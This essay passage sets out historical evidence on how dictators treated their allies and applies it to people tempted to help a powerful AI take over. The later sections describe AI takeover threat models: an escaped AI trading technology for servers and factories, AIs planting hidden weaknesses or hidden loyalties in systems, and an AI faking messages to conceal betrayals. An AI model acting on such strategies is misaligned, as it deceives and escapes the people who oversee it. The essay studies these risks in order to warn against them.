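A ruler who has just taken power by coup is especially likely to purge his officers. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, used news reports to trace purges of officers and security ministers under 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted a removal only if it looked political, for example because the officer was popular or had criticised the ruler, and excluded officers who had fought against the coup. Purges occurred in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule, or one in ten.

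Rulers who came to power by coup purged most at the start of their rule, when other rulers purged least. For about five years, rulers who came to power by coup were significantly more likely to purge than the others.

Sudduth argues that rulers purge when they are safest, not when they are in most danger, as many scholars assume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of officers has a 20 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler this year and expects a 40 per cent chance next year. The ruler can dismiss enough of them to bring next year's chance down to 20 per cent, and those who remain still gain nothing by striking now. If their chance were 40 per cent this year and about to fall, they would do better to strike at once, so the ruler would not dare to provoke them.

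A successful coup makes the new ruler safer, because it has just shown everyone how many armed men support him. Sudduth found that such rulers faced a low risk of another coup at first, but that it then rose quickly. Rulers in general purged more often, and removed higher-ranking officers, in years when the estimated risk of a coup was below their country's usual level. The secrecy that Svolik stresses in his theory matters less here because most of these purges were public.

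Mussolini and Hitler, who took office by appointment, fit this pattern in their treatment of soldiers. Hitler waited seventeen months before attacking the SA, and about three and a half more years before removing the army's leaders. But Sudduth did not count political parties, and Hitler had eliminated the other parties within six months of taking office.

Purges can also come long after a ruler takes power. On 24 January 2026, more than thirteen years after Xi Jinping became China's leader, the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general. Sudduth (2026) gives this as a current example in *Double-Edged Swords*.

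Rulers have good reason to fear the people around them. Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders overthrew 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32. Coups have since become a less common way for dictators to fall. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* links this partly to the decline of military regimes, which made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10 per cent afterwards.

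Most changes at the top are routine. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) covers the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders from 1967 to 2020. In a typical year, a leader dismissed about one in seven of his top officials and moved another one in seven to a different post. Leaders who dismissed more people were more likely to lose power, while those who moved people around were less likely to. Baturo and Olar tried to account for the possibility that secure leaders have less need to dismiss anyone, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect. Their count of dismissals includes some retirements and deaths.

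Belarus is one of their examples. Eight men headed its security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020, and President Alexander Lukashenko moved seven of them to other state jobs, such as ambassador or head of a state company. An official moved in this way keeps his rank and income but has little time to build a following that could protect him.

### Iran, 1979 to 1983

Ruhollah Khomeini, a Shia cleric, led the revolution that overthrew Iran's shah in February 1979, with support from liberals, left-wing guerrillas and communists. He made Mehdi Bazargan, a liberal Muslim engineer, prime minister. But Khomeini's followers ran the revolutionary courts and the Revolutionary Guards, a new armed force, so Bazargan controlled the ministries but had little power to enforce his decisions. He resigned that November, two days after students seized the American embassy, an action Khomeini endorsed.

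In January 1980 Abolhassan Bani-Sadr won Iran's presidency with about three-quarters of the vote, and Khomeini also gave him command of the armed forces. The clerics' party then won control of parliament. In June 1981 Khomeini took back the military command, parliament voted to remove the president, and Khomeini dismissed him. Bani-Sadr fled to France.

His main remaining supporters were the People's Mojahedin, a guerrilla organisation that combined Islam with socialism. On 20 June, as parliament moved against him, they brought huge crowds onto the streets of Tehran, and the Guards opened fire. Bombings that summer killed dozens of government leaders. The government blamed the Mojahedin, and its courts executed thousands of people over the next few years.

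The Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, had welcomed the embassy seizure that brought down Bazargan, as had the Mojahedin. It later supported Khomeini against both Bani-Sadr and the Mojahedin, but it outlasted the Mojahedin by less than two years. The Guards began arresting its leaders in February 1983, and the government banned the party that May.

### Castro's first cabinet

Fidel Castro's guerrillas were the strongest of several groups that drove out the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista on 1 January 1959. At first Castro commanded the armed forces, while Manuel Urrutia, a judge, became president and José Miró Cardona, a well-known lawyer, became prime minister.

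Miró Cardona found that Castro was making the decisions, and resigned after about six weeks. Castro took his place. In July Urrutia publicly criticised communism. Castro resigned, accused Urrutia on television of obstructing the revolution, and returned to office after crowds forced Urrutia out. More than half of the ministers appointed in January had left by the end of the year.

Most of these men lost only their jobs, though many went into exile. But when Huber Matos, a guerrilla commander who governed Camagüey province, resigned in October 1959 in protest at communist influence, a court sent him to prison for twenty years. Unlike the ministers, he had soldiers under his command. Castro kept other partners, including Cuba's old communist party, which merged with his movement in 1961.

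### Allies who kept high office

István Dobi belonged to the left wing of Hungary's Smallholders and became the party's leader in 1947. He was prime minister from December 1948 until 1952, when Rákosi took the post himself, and then ceremonial head of state until 1967. In November 1956, after Soviet troops had crushed Hungary's revolution, he swore in the government they had installed. Dobi held high office for more than eighteen years, and in return he let his party dwindle until it existed only in name. In 1959 he openly joined the communists.

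Józef Cyrankiewicz led the Polish Socialist Party after the war. He resisted a merger with the communists in 1947 but accepted it the next year, after his party had expelled many thousands of members who might have objected. He served as prime minister for more than twenty years in all between 1947 and 1970, under several communist party leaders. When workers in Poznań rose against the government in June 1956, he threatened on the radio to cut off any hand raised against it.

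In the Soviet zone of Germany, Otto Grotewohl led the Social Democrats into a merger with the Communists in 1946 and became joint chairman of the new Socialist Unity Party. He was East Germany's prime minister from 1949 until he died in 1964, but Walter Ulbricht, a communist, controlled the party and, through it, the government.

These men kept their offices, but none of them could refuse the communists anything important without being punished. By that test, the communists had eliminated them as allies. Keeping them in office gave the government continuity and let it claim to represent more than just the communists.

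Other partners gave up just as much and still went to prison. Árpád Szakasits, who led the Hungarian Social Democrats into their merger, was head of state when the police arrested him in 1950, and he stayed in prison until 1956. Max Fechner had led the East German Social Democrats with Grotewohl and became minister of justice. After the workers' uprising of June 1953 he said publicly that the constitution guaranteed the right to strike, and he spent almost three years in prison for it.

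### The satellite parties

The satellite parties of Eastern Europe kept their names, seats, newspapers and offices, and a few of their leaders became ministers. They gave up the right to compete with the communists, oppose the communists' main policies or choose leaders they disliked. From 1963, each of East Germany's four satellite parties had 52 seats in the 500-seat parliament, regardless of how people voted.

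Surviving allies could very occasionally disagree. In March 1972, 14 Christian Democrats in the East German parliament voted against legalising abortion, and 8 deputies abstained. It was the parliament's only vote before the autumn of 1989 that was not unanimous. The communists could tolerate this because they were certain to win and the subject did not affect their power.

In Poland the satellite parties eventually brought down the communist government. The communists allowed a partly free election in June 1989 but reserved 173 of the 460 seats in the lower house for themselves and 103 for their two main satellites, the United People's Party and the Democratic Party. The independent trade union Solidarity won all 161 seats open to it. In August the two satellites changed sides, which gave Solidarity and its new partners 264 seats, and parliament elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki as the first non-communist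 prime minister in more than forty years.

The satellite parties had obeyed the communists for four decades, so they had hardly been planning revenge. They could change sides safely because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would no longer use his army to keep the Polish communists in power. But they could do it only because they had remained separate parties. Partners that had merged with the communists, such as the Polish Socialists, had no deputies of their own to withdraw.

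### Partners who shared power for decades

Mexico's revolutionary generals spent the 1920s fighting over the presidency. In July 1928 a gunman killed Álvaro Obregón, a former president who had just won a second term. The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, then persuaded generals, regional bosses and local parties to form a single party, the National Revolutionary Party, in March 1929. The party, later renamed the Institutional Revolutionary Party, held the presidency until 2000.

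The party depended on a strict limit on each president's time in office. Obregón's supporters had weakened the old ban on re-election so that he could return, and in 1933 the party restored it in full. From 1934 each president ruled for six years with few checks and then left for good. Thousands of other posts changed hands at the same time, so a politician who lost out could wait for the next president instead of rebelling. Rebellion was also a poor alternative, since the government had defeated major revolts by generals in 1923 and 1929.

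Calles, who had founded the ruling party, controlled the presidents who followed him for several years. He chose Lázaro Cárdenas expecting to control him too, but Cárdenas won the support of the unions, the peasants and much of the army. Cárdenas removed Calles's men from the cabinet in 1935 and put Calles on a plane to the United States in April 1936. He then obeyed the ban on re-election and left office in 1940. If he had tried to stay, he would have threatened the prospects of everybody who hoped to succeed him.

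The United Arab Emirates has kept its founding partners, or their heirs, for more than half a century. Seven hereditary rulers formed the federation in 1971 and 1972. They and their successors have made up its Federal Supreme Council, one of the sixteen bodies that Goldring and Matthews studied. Only 16 people had sat on it by 2020. Each ruler governs his own emirate and owes that position to his family, not to the council. Important decisions need five of the seven votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, the two strongest emirates.

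The council has also protected a member. In June 1987 the brother of Sultan al-Qasimi, Sharjah's ruler, announced that Sultan had abdicated and took his place. Within a week the other rulers had restored Sultan. They had a strong interest in doing so because each had relatives who might try the same thing. Abu Dhabi's oil money also gave the poorer emirates a reason to keep the federation. Few new rulers start with partners who have their own territories, dynasties and incomes.

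### What seems to protect an ally

An ally is safer if he has authority or armed force that the ruler did not give him and cannot easily take away. The emirs and Victor Emmanuel had this, and Victor Emmanuel could still dismiss Mussolini in 1943. In the coup regimes, officers and security chiefs who had organised the coup were in the most danger, but dictators purged the other officers and security chiefs less often than they purged comparable civilians. Weapons therefore seem to protect an ally mainly while the ruler does not expect him to use them. This evidence is only moderately strong, because the low rate for those who had not organised the coup is based on only four purges.

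Remaining useful to the ruler also helps an ally survive, but the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. Goldring and Matthews think dictators spare ordinary officers because they need them against protesters and foreign enemies, but did not measure how useful each officer was. Hitler's bargain with the German army lasted more than three years while he needed its help to rearm. But the ruler decides when this protection ends, and an ally can end it sooner by doing his job well. The Tudeh, for example, was useful to Khomeini against his other partners until he had defeated them.

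The best statistical evidence, Sudduth's finding that dictators purge less when a coup is more likely to succeed, supports the idea that rulers fear how their other allies will react. Rulers who ignore this danger are sometimes overthrown. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea is thought to have had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, expected to be next, so he overthrew and executed Macías in 1979.

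But an alliance among threatened partners does not always deter the ruler. Cuttner (2021), in *Frenemies*, models a dictator who chooses which of his partners to attack. In some conditions, a coalition makes an attack more likely because he gains more by defeating several partners together. She also shows that weak dictators, like strong ones, may purge their partners. She did not test these mathematical results against real purges.

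Complete submission has the weakest record. Dobi, Cyrankiewicz and Grotewohl submitted and prospered, but their cases are easy to find because they succeeded, and Szakasits also submitted and was removed anyway. Some broader evidence suggests that loyalty helps. Goldring and Matthews report that after failed coups, dictators tend to keep loyal and long-serving ministers and remove those with high rank or posts such as defence. But most of these ministers probably never had independent power to surrender. A former partner who has given up his party and followers can still look dangerous to a ruler because he once had them.

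## What do these cases suggest to people tempted to side with a powerful AI?

In some accounts of how an AI could take over the world, it has human allies. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might lack factories, soldiers or land. It could offer technology, protection or a share of power to people who had them. Those people would then depend on a partner that was growing stronger to keep its promises, as Hitler's conservative ministers did in 1933. No AI has yet held such power, so arguments about how one would treat its helpers rest on reasoning about incentives and on comparisons with human conquerors and rulers.

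### What an AI could offer its backers

Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, described such a bargain in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was considering an AI that had escaped its developers' control before robots and automated factories were common. It would have enormous skill but few physical resources, and it would run in large data centres that people could find and destroy. It could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind in AI, in return for workers, server farms and robot factories. Some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to check. The AI could also threaten the country or its leader, and point out that another government might accept if this one refused.

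Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that needed servers. Shulman replied that the AI would have many arguments and would make them better than any human politician. It could say that it had nothing against humanity, and that giving its helpers a better deal afterwards "wouldn't be that costly". Shulman thought this was not totally unbelievable.

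Only some of the AI's helpers would be allies in the sense that human rulers have allies. A government with its own territory, power stations and army would be an ally. Someone the AI hired online with stolen money would be a servant, and might not know who had hired them.

Shulman's historical example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people who resented its rule, and Shulman says that "all of those allies wound up gradually being subjugated as well". That is broadly right, but some allies fared better than others. Tlaxcala, which helped Cortés most, kept its own government and some privileges that other towns lacked. But it could no longer refuse the Spanish anything important, so it was more like an ally kept without power than one destroyed.

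Shulman also expects that the more an AI can strengthen each ally, the fewer allies it will need. If it gave one or two friendly countries better weapons and targeting, they might soon be too dangerous for anybody to attack. The first country to accept the AI's offer would therefore be very valuable to it for a while, and the others might never get an offer.

### Why it might not repay them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not keep its bargains with people. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that people could still shut down, which offers humanity a good share of the future in return for being allowed to grow. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against accepting. Their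 argument seems to apply even more strongly to a small group of backers, who would have less to bargain with than humanity as a whole.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would value promises for their own sake. People sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. The two writers think this is because evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a precise sense of when a reputation matters. Developers train AIs by a different process, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect it to produce the same dislike. A young AI might also make a promise sincerely and then outgrow it, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at four.

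Their other reason is the commitment problem, since nobody could punish a superintelligence for cheating. Fear of retaliation keeps two parties honest only until the last round of their dealings. Yudkowsky and Soares think European powers believed they were in the last round when they drove Native Americans off land that treaties had promised them. They also mention Mir Jafar, an army commander whom the British East India Company helped make ruler of Bengal in 1757. The Company soon held the real power there. It deposed him in 1760, then restored him three years later when his successor proved less obedient.

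Yudkowsky and Soares say that many people who rose to power betrayed their backers once they no longer needed them, but add in a footnote that many rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters. Sometimes both happened to the same person. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay comparing AI risks with historical events, cites the Chinese general Wu Sangui, who let a Manchu army through the Great Wall in 1644 to help him against rebels. The Manchus took the throne. They rewarded Wu with a large territory in the south-west and let him keep an army, but in 1673 the emperor moved to take the territory back. Wu rebelled, and the dynasty crushed the revolt three years after his death.

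The footnote weakens the argument from history. If some rulers betray their backers and others reward them, past cases show only that betrayal is possible. The prediction that a powerful AI would betray its backers then has to rest on the claim that it would lack human honour.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the backer's difficulty to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if the car has a better than 80 per cent chance of working. But a clever seller who notices the buyer's ignorance will bring out a broken car. Likewise, an AI has a practical reason to be trustworthy only if people can tell whether it is, and would refuse to help it if it were not.

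Two AIs might solve this problem by reading each other's code. In 2014 the institute published work on a simple program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate. Human backers can't inspect an AI in this way, and they couldn't know whether a tool the AI gave them to do so was genuine.

### Would a reward be too cheap to withhold?

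An AI that cared only slightly about people might still repay its helpers if doing so required almost no sacrifice. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects that an AI expanding its industry at full speed would wreck the human habitat, but that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth.

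Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that took over would have at least a weak motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because somebody else, such as aliens, might reward it. But he sees a 20 per cent chance that a weak motive would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, caught in an industrial race with other AIs, or never get around to protecting people. Together, these figures give roughly a 70 per cent chance that a weak motive exists and is enough.

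Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die in an AI takeover, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. A weak motive to spare people would not stop an AI from killing them in order to win, or afterwards if it still felt threatened. Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative, and others who have read his notes disagree with his numbers. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back.

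This argument offers a would-be ally less comfort than it seems to, because such a weak motive would protect people who had refused to help as well as those who had helped. The ally needs a reason for the AI to treat him better than everyone else. Greenblatt mentions one, that sparing people might help the AI to keep human allies "for some transitional period", but that reason would no longer apply once the period ended. Also, the reward that would take the AI few resources is only survival, possibly in a shelter on a ruined planet, and an ally to whom the AI had promised a country would be asking for much more.

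Being able to reward its human allies easily does not give an AI a reason to do so. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI that does not care about people at all and gives them resources only in return for what they contribute or to avoid the damage they could do. If this AI could produce 97 per cent as much without human help, it would give up at most 3 per cent of its resources to keep that help. If people could also destroy 4 per cent of its full output, it would give up at most 7 per cent.

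Suppose also that people need 5 per cent of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. The 7 per cent is enough, but it may not last. If the AI's output grows tenfold and people can do no more damage than before, their 4 per cent becomes 0.4 per cent, and the most they can get falls from 7 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

Mohseni also finds that if several groups can provide the same thing, the AI can play them off against one another, and each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. This undermines one of the AI's best arguments in Shulman's scenario, that somebody else will help if this government refuses. If that is true, the government is replaceable and has little reason to expect a generous reward.

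Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites as an opponent of this view, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who expect AIs to trade peacefully add that an attempted takeover could fail, and that every ally an AI recruits could expose it. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI that outbid them for land, energy and materials could leave them worse off without attacking anybody. The model rests on the unproven assumption that AIs will become independent of people as they become more capable.

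### Honest AIs and rival AIs

An AI might keep its promises because it wanted to. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that current AI systems are more honest and patient than people. Their developers reward them for good behaviour, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. A takeover would mean that the AI's training to accept human control had failed, but the AI might still have fairly good values. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that some misaligned AIs might prefer deals to aggression for partly moral reasons.

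The evidence for this comes from AIs that people can still correct. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but expect that a superintelligence would not. An AI that recruited allies for a takeover would already have deceived or defied its developers, so its allies would have to believe that it was loyal to them in particular.

In the deals that Redwood Research has in mind, people would pay an early misaligned AI, through a foundation, to help them guard against more dangerous AIs later. They would agree to this while the AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and most of the payment would wait until they could check what it had done. The AI would bear the risk that people might break their word, whereas a person who helps an AI to seize power bears the risk that the AI will break its word.

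Competition between several AIs could also restrain them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers an AI that is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything people have, some of them move to a rival's territory. For example, taking everything might bring it 100 this year and 20 in every later year, while taking a moderate amount might bring it 50 every year. Moderation is then the better choice for the AI if it values each year's income more than 62.5 per cent as much as the previous year's.

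The same calculation can hold without rivals, because people who have lost everything produce less. Thompson expects AIs to be patient, since they need not die. In the worst case, the AI is short-sighted, nobody can punish it, and people can't leave. Even then, people could refuse to produce more than they need unless the AI pays them in advance.

These incentives protect people who keep producing something the AI wants. They do much less for an ally who helps only once, such as by handing over a data centre, because he then has nothing left to withhold. Mohseni adds that competition among AIs can raise what they pay people only up to the value of human help, and that this value disappears once the AIs no longer need the help.

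An AI might still repay its allies to show other AIs that it could be trusted. But this works only if the others judge it by how it treats humans. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the risk to their reputations did not stop European powers from breaking treaties with Native Americans. AIs that could read each other's code would also have better evidence of whether to trust each other.

Generous AIs might not last, either. In another of Mohseni's results, AIs that keep everything for themselves grow faster than those that share, unless somebody punishes the selfish ones enough. If the generous ones leave people 5 per cent of their resources and monitors catch one selfish AI in ten, the monitors have to confiscate at least half of what it holds to cancel out the advantage of being selfish.

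### Helping a person to seize power with AI

People may find it easier to imagine siding with a human leader who has powerful AI than with the AI itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could use AI to take over even an established democracy. Dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but AI systems that obeyed one person could do all these jobs. Forethought warns that the new ruler could then replace the people who had supported the coup, even his closest allies.

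This would remove most of what has protected rulers' allies in the past. Rulers have had to keep at least some insiders content, because insiders have overthrown far more dictators than popular uprisings have. Myerson's captains could refuse to fight for a ruler who cheated them, but a ruler whose army consists of obedient machines has little reason to fear that.

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the head of an American government AI project carries out a plot without a human accomplice. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. The military buys drones and tanks that run on these later systems, tests them and finds nothing wrong. When the president moves towards war, the project head has combat robots surround the White House.

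A leader who did want accomplices might offer them AI systems of their own, but the accomplices would struggle, as the military would, to find out whose orders those systems would follow. The rulers of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, have been secure partners partly because none of them got his emirate from the others.

Accomplices would have the most influence before the leader had finished replacing people with AI. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup, and that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. These rules are meant to protect the public, but they would also keep a leader dependent on his partners. An ally who helped abolish them would make the same mistake as the Italian liberals who voted for the Acerbo law.

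A human leader might feel gratitude or friendship that an AI would not, though friendship did not save Röhm. Davidson points out that people willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or vengeful, but he also thinks a ruler with no rivals and abundant wealth would have less practical reason to mistreat people. The leader might also misjudge his own AI. Forethought notes that a coup carried out with secretly misaligned systems might succeed only until those systems took power themselves. The leader's promises would then be worthless even if he meant them.

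### How far the comparison with human rulers holds

Allies of human rulers have been safer when they had force of their own, when the ruler still needed them, or when he feared how his other allies would react. Nobody has tested whether these conditions would protect the allies of an AI, so what follows is inference.

A country allied with an AI might have an army, or control the electricity and chips the AI ran on. Early in a takeover, these assets would matter a great deal. But the army would stop being independent if the AI supplied its weapons or wrote their software. Shulman told Patel that AIs could build hidden weaknesses into the systems they designed.

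Having military force could also make an ally a target, as it did for officers who had organised coups. An AI that was winning but not yet safe would have the most reason to attack a partner who could still hurt it. Later, if the AI became much stronger, the ally's army might not matter at all. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies theories of bargaining and war only to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He thinks these theories no more apply to much stronger AIs than to people who step on anthills.

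Human rulers always need somebody, and a compliant ally can sometimes be that person. Cyrankiewicz lasted more than twenty years because the Polish communists still wanted a prime minister. An AI would probably need people longest for physical work, such as running power stations and making chips. If its robots could build more robots, it might need nobody, and an ally who helped build them would be making himself unnecessary.

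A ruler's fear of alarming his other allies restrains him only if they can find out what he has done and still act on it. An AI that controlled communications could hide the loss of one ally from the rest, perhaps by sending messages in that ally's name. The others might also wait too long to act, and the AI, like the partner who gained a unit of power each year, could become too strong to stop.

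Comparing an AI to human rulers may make it look more dangerous to its allies than it would be. Many rulers removed their allies out of fear. Borgia's captains had already rebelled once, and Hitler needed to reassure the army before he could take the presidency. An AI with overwhelming power would have no such fears. It would have no relatives or followers who wanted the allies' posts, and it might not resent owing the allies something. The risk of siding with an AI therefore can't be estimated from the rate at which dictators purged their regimes' founders.

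But the comparison may also make an AI look safer than it would be. A ruler who has lost interest in an ally can usually leave him alone, since the ruler needs a country with people in it. If Greenblatt is right about industrial expansion, an indifferent AI could kill its former allies without deciding to betray them. Many defeated allies of human rulers escaped abroad, as Ferenc Nagy, Mikołajczyk and Bani-Sadr did, but there might be nowhere to go after a worldwide takeover. Victor Emmanuel could wait more than twenty years for Mussolini to weaken, but an AI might never weaken.

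### Questions to ask before helping

The historical cases and the models suggest some questions for anyone who receives an offer from an AI, or from a person who plans to seize power with one.

1. What could the ally still refuse a year after the takeover? If the answer is nothing important, he would be giving up his independence in return for a promise.
2. Where does his power come from? Weapons, money and software that the new ruler supplied don't count, because the ruler may be able to take them back or switch them off.
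3. What will the new ruler need from him afterwards? Opening a network or signing an order is useful only once.
4. Could somebody else provide the same help? If so, he has little to bargain with, however urgent the offer sounds.
5. Whom is he helping to remove? He may turn out to need them, as the German Nationalists needed the communists' seats.
6. How would he learn that another ally had been cheated? He needs a way of reaching the others that the new ruler does not control.
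7. What evidence of honesty does he have that a dishonest partner could not also produce? Small promises kept early prove little, because a partner who meant to cheat later would keep them too.
8. How much of the reward can he get in advance, and could he keep it? Borgia paid his captains before he had them strangled.
9. What would happen if he refused and told others about the offer? An AI that has to ask for help probably can't yet manage without it, so a refusal could still make a difference.
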